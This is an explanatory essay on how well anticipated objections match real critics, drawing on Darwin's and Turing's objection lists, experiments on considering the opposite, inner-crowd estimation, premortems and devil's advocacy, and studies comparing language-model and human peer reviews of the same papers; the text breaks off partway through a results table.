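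Discover's article on the paper, also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, notes as a weakness that the analysis leaves out everyone who spotted the trick, and that these people tended to do better on the logic problems. Perhaps the people who remained were not paying attention. That might explain why they stuck with whatever answer the screen attributed to them, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected the bad arguments more often than the good ones.

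When Trouche and colleagues made the swap, people thought both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Planners cannot deceive themselves this way, since they know who wrote the reply to the union official and want it to succeed. They could give the reply to a colleague who opposes the scheme. The experiment doesn't show how many objections that colleague would find, because the participants only had to accept or reject an answer and didn't have to explain what was wrong with it.

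### Darwin's difficulties

In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin*, written mainly in 1876 and published uncut in 1958, Darwin says that critics raised very few objections that he "had not at least noticed and attempted to answer". He credits a "golden rule" of immediately writing down any fact or thought that went against his general results, because he had learned that he forgot these more readily than favourable ones.

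Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) can be used to compare the objections an author anticipated with those his critics raised. Darwin argues that species change because individuals with useful variations leave more offspring, a process he called natural selection. In a chapter called "Difficulties on Theory", he considers why intermediate forms are so rare and how small changes could have produced an organ as complex as the eye. Later chapters cover instincts, the sterility of hybrids and the gaps in the fossil record.

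Three later critics raised five objections relevant to this list. In 1871 the zoologist St George Mivart argued that the early stages of an organ would be useless, so natural selection could not favour them.

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin made three points in an 1867 review. First, breeders improve animals quickly and then more and more slowly, which suggests that variation has limits. Second, a single animal with a new advantage must mate with ordinary ones. If offspring are a blend of their parents, as most naturalists then thought, its young keep half the advantage, their young keep a quarter, and so on until the advantage disappears. Third, the animal will probably die before it breeds. If 10,000 out of a million animals survive to breed, each has a 1% chance, so one with twice the usual chance still has only 2%.

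The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, objected that there had not been enough time. In 1862 he calculated from the Earth's rate of heat loss that its crust had probably solidified about 100 million years ago.

In the table below, "anticipated" means Darwin had made the same criticism of the same part of the theory with about the same force. "Weaker form" means he had made the criticism without the reasoning that made it hard to answer.

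| Later objection | What Darwin had written in 1859 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The beginnings of an organ would be useless | Any organ that could not have formed by small steps would destroy the theory; he looks for useful early stages of the eye | Anticipated |
| Variation has limits | People often assert this but cannot prove it | Weaker form |
| Interbreeding dilutes a new trait | Interbreeding keeps a species uniform; he does not work out what happens to a single new variant | Weaker form |
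| A single favoured animal will probably die before breeding | No equivalent; one example has natural selection favour an individual wolf | Missed |
| There has not been enough time | Readers may think time too short; he replies with geological evidence of great age | Weaker form |

Darwin might have disputed the one rating of "missed". In the fifth edition (1869) he wrote that he had always seen that a single unusual variation would rarely last, but had not appreciated *how* rarely until he read Jenkin. By that account, he had anticipated a weaker form of the objection. But he wrote this after reading the review, and the first edition contains no such warning. He also revised the passage about the wolf, and told the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace that he had been "blind" on the point. From then on he relied more on small differences shared by many individuals.

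By this count Darwin's claim is roughly true, since he had noticed four of the five, but noticing an objection is a low standard. In 1845, after reading the geologist Adam Sedgwick's attack on an earlier book about evolution, he wrote to a friend that he was pleased to have overlooked none of Sedgwick's arguments, though he had put them to himself "as feebly as milk & water". Darwin had also thought of the objection about time and prepared a geologist's answer to it, but Thomson made it as a physicist. Darwin called Thomson's view one of his "sorest troubles".

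Jenkin wrongly assumed that offspring inherit a simple blend of their parents' traits, and Thomson underestimated the age of the Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years, but these mistakes don't affect the count.

Darwin also didn't come up with the whole list alone. He showed the botanist Joseph Hooker a long draft in 1847, received notes on it, and spent years discussing the subject with other scientists. His golden rule was mainly a way to collect other people's published facts before he forgot them. So the 1859 list shows what a careful author can do after more than a decade of real criticism. The planner has much less to draw on after an hour with an imaginary official.

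### Turing's nine objections

Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing saw no good reason to deny that a machine thinks if it does well enough at this game.

Turing then answered nine objections that critics might raise. The first two were that God gave souls only to humans and that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. The next four were that mathematical logic limits what machines can prove, that machines have no feelings, that there are many things they will never do (fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream), and that they do only what people tell them to. Two more were that the nervous system works continuously, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps, and that human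 behaviour follows no complete set of rules. The last was that telepathy might let the questioner tell the human from the machine. Turing thought the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming and, as Experimental History notes, proposed a telepathy-proof room. Later critics have not been much concerned with telepathy.

Several of these objections came from real people. The objection that a machine does only what people tell it to goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. The objection about feelings came from a 1949 lecture by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson.

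Thirty years later, the philosopher John Searle imagined being locked in a room with a rule book, written in English, for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer programmed with the same rules would only be following them, so its good answers wouldn't show that it understands Chinese either.

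Turing had anticipated a weaker form of Searle's criticism of his test. Jefferson had already complained that a machine might produce the right words without feeling or knowing anything. Turing replied that the only way to be certain a machine thinks would be to *be* the machine, and that nobody demands such proof from other people. But Searle's thought experiment puts a person in the machine's place, and that person reports no understanding. Many philosophers answer that understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and room. Whether or not they are right, Turing's reply to Jefferson no longer settles the matter.

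Searle also published a list of replies to his own argument. He labelled each with the universities where he had heard it, such as Yale or Berkeley, so this list too came largely from real critics.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a different machine, which only looks up replies. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone could type at each point in a conversation of, say, an hour. No physical memory could hold all these replies, but Block's argument required only that the machine be possible in principle. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Unlike Searle, he allowed that another computer giving exactly the same replies might be intelligent, depending on how it produced them.

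Turing's list did not include this objection. The nearest thing to it is his remark that an oral examination can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing clearly had memorised answers in mind, so the remark could be called a weaker form of Block's point, but he made it to show that questioning works, while Block argues that no amount of questioning within the hour could expose the machine. The objection was not especially hard to find, since the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a version of it in 1956, only six years after Turing's paper.

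Neither Darwin and Turing nor their best-known critics are typical. An objection that the author has already answered well seldom makes a critic famous, so a list of famous objections makes the author look less prepared than he was. But people still read Darwin's and Turing's own lists of objections because the work behind them lasted. Most authors who overlooked a fatal objection went out of print, and nobody has counted the objections they missed.

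## Consider-the-opposite exercises and second guesses

In a consider-the-opposite exercise, people explain why their own conclusion could be wrong, without having to imagine an opponent and guess what that person thinks. For example, a planner who has concluded that minibuses will save money would have to explain how they might cost more.

The studies below measured people's confidence, their judgements or the accuracy of their estimates. None compared the reasons people gave with the objections real critics raised.

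### A task instead of an appeal

Telling people to be unbiased doesn't tell them how, and most people think they are already being fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this instruction with one that gives people a specific method. In one experiment, students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting their view and one opposing it. The researchers told some students to be as objective as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had gone the other way.

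Students who tried to be objective still found the study they agreed with more convincing, and their views became more extreme. Those who considered the opposite result showed little sign of either bias. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on the questions people choose when testing an impression of someone's personality. The two experiments had about 150 participants in total.

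### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right. On ten questions they did only this, and on ten more they first listed every reason they could find for and against each answer.

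Without the lists, the 68 people in the analysis were 72.0% confident on average but right 62.9% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the lists, they were 69.7% confident and right 66.9% of the time, so the gap fell to 2.8 points.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without writing reasons (points) | Overconfidence after writing reasons (points) |
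|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One against | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three changes in overconfidence could be due to chance. Of the three exercises, only writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy at each level of confidence.

The reasons people wrote suggest why self-criticism is hard. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people they had asked to argue against their own answer, because these people had written only or mostly reasons *for* it. People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often used the reason against only to qualify the reason for. A planner who has written "minibuses are cheaper to run" may likewise add "though perhaps not by much" and never consider the drivers' contract.

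People also made little use of the opposing reasons they found. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (correlation 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Listing reasons seems to have lowered people's confidence overall without helping them see which answers deserved less confidence.

Considering the opposite can also weaken anchoring, the pull of a previously suggested number. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that experts were less swayed by a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it.

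More recently, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as a giant panda's lifespan, and to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The ranges contained it only about 30% of the time. Some participants then had to assume that their estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new estimate and range. Their new ranges did no better. Participants were asked to think of reasons but not to write them down, which may partly explain why the results were less encouraging than those from 1980.

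### When more reasons backfire

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about the bias and urging them to work harder did not reduce it, but having them write an explanation for an outcome that hadn't happened reduced it greatly.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested whether listing more reasons would help more. They gave 79 students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about an average 48% chance of winning. Others learned who had won and then estimated what chance they would have given the winner without knowing, and they averaged 58%. Students who first listed two ways the other side could have won averaged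 54%, not significantly different from either figure, while those who had to list ten averaged 68%.

Sanna and colleagues argue that the students took the difficulty of finding ten other ways the Gurkha war could have ended as a sign that few existed. Students who found the task harder did rate the actual result as more likely. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes a follow-up about a football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives backfired there too, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. These experiments come from one research group, and the Gurkha war experiment had only about 20 students in each condition.

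The students who had to list ten ways produced 8.8 on average, compared with 1.8 for those asked for two. A longer list can therefore cover more of what critics will say and still leave its author more confident. A planner who struggles to find a tenth objection to the minibuses may have a sound plan, or may not know enough about drivers' contracts.

### What a second guess adds

These experiments don't show how much people's self-criticism depends on the thinking behind their original answer. Numerical estimates provide indirect evidence, because researchers can measure the error in each guess and check whether the errors in two guesses are correlated.

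Suppose a night bus route carries 400 passengers, and a planner first guesses 440 and then 370. The average is 405, closer than either guess, because one was too high and the other too low. If the second guess had been 430, the average would have been 435, hardly better than the first guess.

Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy. They estimated that a second guess made immediately was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and one made three weeks later about a third as much. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that averaging helps, but did not confirm that waiting increases the benefit.

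In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested whether considering the opposite makes a second guess more useful. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, then had about half of them assume that each of their guesses was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The other students just guessed again.

| Guess averaged with a person's first guess | Reduction in error | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date |
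|---|---|---|
| Own second guess, no special instruction | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Own second guess after considering the opposite | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person's first guess | 7.1% | 17.6% |

On these figures, considering the opposite gave a bit more than half the benefit of asking someone else, though chance could just barely explain the difference. The advantage of considering the opposite over an ordinary second guess is also uncertain. Gomilsek and colleagues report that a reanalysis with other accuracy measures reached different conclusions about it. In their own experiment, considering the opposite beat an ordinary second guess only when they left out the participants with the largest gains and losses. Asking someone else gave the more accurate average in about 50% of comparisons, and asking oneself again did so in about 43%.

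### The mathematics of shared errors

Suppose everyone who estimates a number shares a bias b, so their guesses are too high by b on average. The guesses vary around that average with variance σ², and the errors of any two guesses have correlation ρ. One guess's deviation from the average doesn't help predict another's if ρ is 0, and is identical to it if ρ is 1. One person's guesses are correlated because people have their own tendencies, such as overestimating the size of crowds.

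The average of n guesses is wrong by b plus the average of their n deviations. The variance of that average has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n². The expected squared error is therefore

b² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Say that everyone estimating the passengers on a bus route relies on an old count that is 20 too high, so b² is 400, and that σ² is 1,600. The expected squared errors are then:

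| Guesses averaged | All from one person (ρ = 0.5) | From independent people (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 1,280 | 560 |
| Unlimited | 1,200 | 400 |

Averaging unlimited guesses from one person reduces the variance only to ρσ². Asking 1/ρ independent people once each achieves the same reduction, so at ρ = 0.5 two people are enough. The remaining 400 comes from the old count, and neither method removes it.

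Results from real guessing contests fit this pattern well. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses from three annual competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors guessed the number of small objects in a container for a prize of €100,000. Setting aside improvement with practice, unlimited guesses from one person would have been worth about as much as guesses from 1.5 people, which implies a ρ of about two-thirds.

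Waiting between guesses did help here. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when they made both at once and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. But van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited guesses and very long gaps, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Players chose their own timing and could talk to one another, so the effect of waiting is less certain than in a controlled experiment.

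The shared bias was also large. In 2015, the container held 22,186 casino chips, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278, which is 86% too high. (A few enormous guesses affect the geometric mean less than they affect the ordinary average.)

People who know a task well may gain nothing from making a second guess. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, participants were much more accurate, but each person's guesses varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, although averaging guesses from different people still did.

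### Guessing as someone who disagrees

If correlated errors are the problem, one remedy is to make the second guess as different as possible from the first. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) asked people to guess again as someone they often disagreed with. Across five experiments with 6,425 adults, they reported that this improved the average of the two guesses more than an ordinary second guess did. Answering as a friend who usually agreed with them was no better than an ordinary second guess, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*.

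In *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, Fiechter (2024) reanalysed the data and argued that the benefit was an illusion. The original analysis did not account for the method working better on some questions than others, so a benefit on a few questions could look like a general one.

Van de Calseyde and Efendić then ran three new experiments with 2,884 people in total, described in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025). Two of the experiments used 120 questions and the third used 30, compared with 6 to 12 in the original experiments. Guessing as a disagreeing friend lowered the correlation between first and second guesses from about 0.75 to 0.33, but only one of the three experiments showed a clear overall gain in accuracy over an ordinary second guess.

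Imagining a disagreeing friend's answer worked better than making an ordinary second guess on 67% to 87% of the hardest questions, where first guesses were far off. On the easiest questions, an ordinary second guess did better 63% to 70% of the time, because the imagined friend's answer pulled a good first guess away from the truth. A planner who doesn't know the right answer can't easily tell which kind of question they face.

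### From numbers to objections

These results apply to objections only by analogy, because the planner combines lists of objections rather than averaging them. Averaging can cancel out errors when some guesses are too high and others too low, but it can't fill in objections missing from the lists. Adding a second list can't reduce coverage and may increase it, though it may also add objections that are wrong.

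Correlation matters in both cases, but the calculation is different. Suppose each list has a 60% chance of missing any given objection. Two independent lists both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so together they cover 64% of objections. If the two lists' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss it rises to 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, and coverage falls to 52%.

The 0.5 in that example is invented. The guessing contests don't provide the right value, because judging how many chips are in a container takes different knowledge and skills from finding fault with a transport plan. The limit of two people doesn't carry over either, since how much a planner's tenth list adds depends on which objections the planner could think of. The closest counterpart to the shared bias b is a fact that neither the planner nor any colleague knows, such as the ban on split shifts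 in a contract none of them has read.

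## Premortems and assigned devil's advocates

A planner who works alone can only combine their own lists of objections. In a planning meeting, some of the other people know facts that the planner doesn't. For example, the depot manager has read the drivers' contract and knows that it bans split shifts. But the manager may keep quiet because the plan is the boss's or because everyone else seems pleased with it. The team then never hears an objection that someone in the room had already thought of.

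To draw out such doubts, organisations appoint a devil's advocate or hold a premortem, in which everyone assumes that the plan has failed and writes down why. Most of the experiments below measured confidence, the number of reasons given or the effect on a group's thinking. One came closest to measuring coverage by comparing teams' lists with what had gone wrong in a real project, but none used the objections of real critics.

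### Klein's procedure

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions, set out the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007):

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally consider impolitic.
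4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all.
5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Participants in a premortem assume the plan has already failed and explain why, whereas in an ordinary review they consider what might go wrong. This lets them name a cause without having to predict failure or seem disloyal. Because they write their answers separately, the first speaker doesn't set the topic for everyone else.

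Klein describes a premortem that brought out both an objection and an answer the team already had. The project was to provide new software for planning military air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some laptops in the field, so people who needed quick results would wait hours. The developers already had a shortcut, but had been reluctant to mention it.

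A premortem can't bring out a fact that nobody present knows. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, offers a partial remedy in its 2017 guide *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The guide suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project.

A premortem can also show a team the gaps in its knowledge. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes two premortems by a six-person team designing a tablet for libraries to lend to people with little computer experience. The team imagined a librarian who makes the device sound difficult, and realised that they had only ever worked with librarians who were keen on the project. They responded with ideas such as a demonstration mode and written guides, though a librarian who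 wasn't keen might have asked for something else. In about an hour and a half, the team listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had considered before. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee completeness, and that in high-hazard work it should complement more deliberate methods, not replace them.

### The 30% figure

To support the method, Klein wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had found in 1989 that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

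Mitchell and colleagues found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% *more* reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The online chapter *The premortem* corrects Klein's sentence by pointing out that the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

Klein's version has spread more widely than the original. EFCOG tells its members that the technique increases the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) omits the word "correctly" but still describes the gain as an increase in the ability to identify reasons.

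The difference matters because a longer list may not cover more of the objections real critics raise. A premortem that adds three objections to the planner's list of ten could raise coverage from 5/12 to 8/12 if real critics raise all three, or leave it at 5/12 if they raise none.

### Confidence and longer lists

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem. Three others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a fifth served as a control. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

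Veinott and colleagues consider the fall in confidence useful because planners are usually overconfident. But this plan had no known outcome, unlike the general-knowledge questions in the consider-the-opposite experiments, so nobody could check whether the students' confidence had become more accurate. The later recovery is just as hard to judge, because the students may have repaired the plan or only reassured themselves.

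Assuming failure seems to matter more than just picturing the future. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a small experiment in which 53 students read a plan that gave email users five days to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between doing a premortem alone and in a group, but it was too small to show that the two work equally well.

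Premortems have also helped professionals produce better lists. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) summarises an experiment in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms had to think of ways a client might be committing fraud (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009, *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*). According to Dickinson, a premortem produced more and better risks than brainstorming did.

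A team can also find a serious objection and then leave the plan much as it was. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in all, that were each spending a year making a computer game. On average, a team named 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

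### The torpedo fuse

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, used a real project as the standard. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. According to Dickinson, 51 used a premortem and 50 used brainstorming. After training in one of the two methods, each team had 45 minutes to study the same plan, list its risks and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near a target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

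The scenario came from a historical case, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. They were especially interested in its "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that the people on the original project had missed. A panel of senior faculty members, who didn't know which method had produced each team's list, decided which of the listed risks matched the black swans. The panel served as the matcher, as in the example of the planner's list, but it compared the risks with events from the case instead of objections in reviewers' letters.

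Premortem teams were better than brainstorming teams at naming the black swans. They also recommended more effective changes to the plan and listed significantly more "quality" risks, those the panel scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. This measure differs slightly from precision because it also requires creativity. A panel might not find "the app accepts only bank cards" creative, even though it is plausible and could make the minibus scheme fail.

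The result shows that premortem teams named more black swans than brainstormers, but not what share of them either group named. Premortem teams would come out ahead if they named nine in ten and the brainstormers eight, but also if they named two in ten and the brainstormers one, in which case both methods would miss most of the disasters. With four to six people per team, each method had only nine to twelve teams, all working on one plan, so the advantage might be quite different for another plan, such as one for a bus service.

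Gallop and colleagues suggest that the premortem counteracts "deliberate ignorance" and helps team members offer different perspectives. In the abstract of his dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop argues that it makes criticism safe. The experiment can't have tested this very hard, because participants were criticising a plan the researchers had given them, not one their boss had written. In a real organisation, the premortem might help more, because people are holding more back, or less, because they don't believe they can speak freely.

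Some participants may also have had an advantage over the original project team, because engineers learn from famous failures and may have known about torpedo fuse problems that came to light only after the historical project. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but this knowledge would still make both look better at foresight than they are.

Real failures are a useful standard because a risk that struck the project was certainly worth worrying about, whereas an objection in a review may not be. But a team gets no credit for predicting a serious risk that the project happened to escape.

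Suppose the minibus scheme collapses because the company behind the app goes bankrupt, which no reviewer had mentioned. A planner who had listed bankruptcy would get credit for predicting the failure but not for matching a reviewer's objection. Real critics also object to things that never show up as failures. If the scheme instead ran smoothly for years but night cleaners without bank cards walked home, the city's records might show a success, but the cleaners' objection would still be a good one.

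A team could therefore name every black swan and still miss most of the objections its reviewers would raise. The torpedo experiment is a good reason to prefer a premortem to brainstorming, but it offers little support for skipping the reviewers. It included no independent critics, so we don't know whether they would have found more or fewer of the black swans than the teams did.

### What later reviews added

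EFCOG's figures come from real projects at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility in South Carolina. Staff there ran 39 premortems over almost eight years and listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. After a premortem, project teams usually sort the risks by activity, such as design, construction or testing, and then review each activity for anything missing. Of the 425 risks on the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems, and the later reviews added the other 112.

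The 74% is best read as an upper limit on coverage. Premortems found 313 of at least 425 risks, and every further risk that both exercises missed would lower the share. The later reviewers started from the premortem list and looked for additions, so they produced no independent list to compare with it. Both the original list and the additions came from inside the organisation.

The premortems missed serious risks as well as minor ones. About 19% of the premortem risks on the registers were serious, meaning they were either in the "high" category or major events outside the project's control. EFCOG reports that the later reviews found serious, moderate and low risks in roughly the same proportions, which implies that they added about 20 serious risks.

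EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found more because the teams knew more by then and because they worked through guide lists and standard risk categories. A guide list can prompt people to use what they already know, so a planner could use one in the premortem without waiting for better information. For example, the planner could bring a checklist from another city's bus scheme.

Outside critics can also run premortems on plans they didn't write. In an Atlantic Council article, the leader of an external red team that reviewed concepts and strategies for the US Defense Department from 2002 to 2007 recalls that the premortem taught both the red team and the plan's sponsors something new in every one of a couple of dozen reviews. This is testimony from an enthusiast, without a comparison group.

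### Assigned and sincere dissent

In a premortem, some people write down doubts they really have, and others invent a reason for failure just to have something to write. A devil's advocate may have to invent every objection. Psychologists have compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, mainly by measuring how each affects the rest of the group.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues published *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, an experiment in which people faced either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. People knew that the first kind of advocate held the assigned view and that the second didn't, but they didn't know what the third believed. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the advocates did.

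The advocate who really held the view still had the weaker effect, even though the others knew the belief was sincere, so a lack of belief can't explain it. Being assigned the role seems to have been enough to weaken the effect. Nemeth's explanation emphasises the courage of a person who maintains an unpopular view and becomes less popular for it. An assigned advocate doesn't lose popularity, and the listeners don't have to wonder why anyone would go to such trouble.

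In another 2001 experiment by Nemeth's group, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. This supports the UK Ministry of Defence's warning that a token devil's advocate can leave a team more confident in a bad plan.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared sincere disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate in 2002, with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. After finding out which option each person preferred, they formed groups of three in which either all the members agreed or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how far the groups favoured information that supported their preferred option. Sincere disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

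Confidence partly explained the difference. Groups whose members really disagreed were less sure of their choice, and less confident groups were more willing to look at information against it. A group that knows its critic was assigned to disagree has less reason to doubt itself.

Outside the laboratory, a difference in knowledge may widen the gap. Colleagues who sincerely oppose the minibuses usually have a reason, and they may know something relevant, such as that a similar scheme failed in the last city where they worked. The planner assigns the role of devil's advocate to whoever is free that afternoon, and that person may have no such knowledge.

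Defenders of devil's advocacy can fairly reply that most meetings have no sincere dissenter, and that assigned dissent is better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments supports them. People generally made better decisions when they received an expert's recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique than with the recommendation alone. The evidence was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions.

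In many experiments of this type, however, the researchers had written the critique in advance. Participants benefited from reading a competent critique and didn't have to produce one themselves. A colleague with an hour to prepare may write a much weaker one.

The studies comparing assigned and sincere dissent also don't show how many of a sincere opponent's objections an assigned advocate raises, because they measured how dissent affected the listeners. An advocate could raise all of those objections and have little effect on the group, or raise only two and start a useful argument. To measure coverage, researchers would have to record what the advocate and the sincere dissenter each said about the same plan and count the matches.

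Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found their sincere dissenters by looking for people who already disagreed, not by instructing people to dissent. The planner can do the same by asking colleagues privately what they think of the minibuses before deciding whom to invite to the meeting. If everyone in the office likes the scheme, the planner will have to look for an opponent elsewhere.

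## Language models and human referees reviewing the same papers

Scientific peer review offers the best comparison between simulated and real critics, because both can read the same manuscript. Researchers give a language model a paper that independent scientists, called referees, have already criticised, and count how many of the referees' objections the model also raises. None of the studies of imagined opponents, premortems or devil's advocates counted this overlap.

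A model that an author runs on a paper before submission is a simulated critic. This is not self-critique, because the model didn't write the paper. In the studies below, researchers ran the models and no author sorted through the results. The studies therefore show what criticism a model can offer an author, but not how much of it the author would take seriously.

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Parsa and Rezaei's summary, GPT-4's comments could overlap with human reviewers' comments about as much as human reviewers' comments overlapped with one another, and many authors found GPT-4's comments useful. Later studies used stronger models, and some also assessed the quality of the objections.

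### Three models and 82 papers

Kim and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in May 2026. They had the official reviews for 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*, and the manuscript versions the reviewers had seen. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) then reviewed the papers. The models could read each paper's supplementary files, run its code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the reviews.

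The models were told to raise at most five objections, all of them significant. They wrote 4.2 on average, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections from humans and models. The AI objections had a distinctive layout, so the scientists could probably tell which were which, and their opinions of AI may have influenced some ratings.

The table shows what share of one human reviewer's objections had a counterpart in other reviews of the same paper.

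| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same part and same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 44% | 26% |
| One AI reviewer | 64% | 27% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83% | 46% |

By the stricter standard, one model did about as well as a second human, though its list was half as long. On these averages, the model raised 4.2 objections, which matched 2.4 of the reviewer's 8.8. The models covered a larger share of the human objections that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported. One model covered 36% of these, and three covered 59%.

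The gap between the two columns matters to an author preparing for review. Three models pointed to most of the places that a human reviewer criticised, but made the same criticism only about half the time. In the minibus example, a planner could learn that the costing is weak and update the fuel prices, when the economist's objection is about overtime.

About 74% of the AI objections had a counterpart in at least one human review. The other 26% were about as likely to be correct, though a smaller share of the correct ones were highly significant (58%, compared with 64% for the matched objections). In one unmatched objection, GPT-5.2 said that a chemistry paper claimed "stereo-controlled" changes to drug molecules, meaning control over which mirror-image or other spatial form results, but didn't report the proportions of the different forms. A chemist agreed that this was important, named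 a compound in which it probably mattered, and noted that no human reviewer had mentioned it.

The scientists picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper by overall quality, and Kim and colleagues compared both with the models. In the table below, significance is scored from 0 to 2 for correct objections only. The last column gives the share of objections that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

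| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
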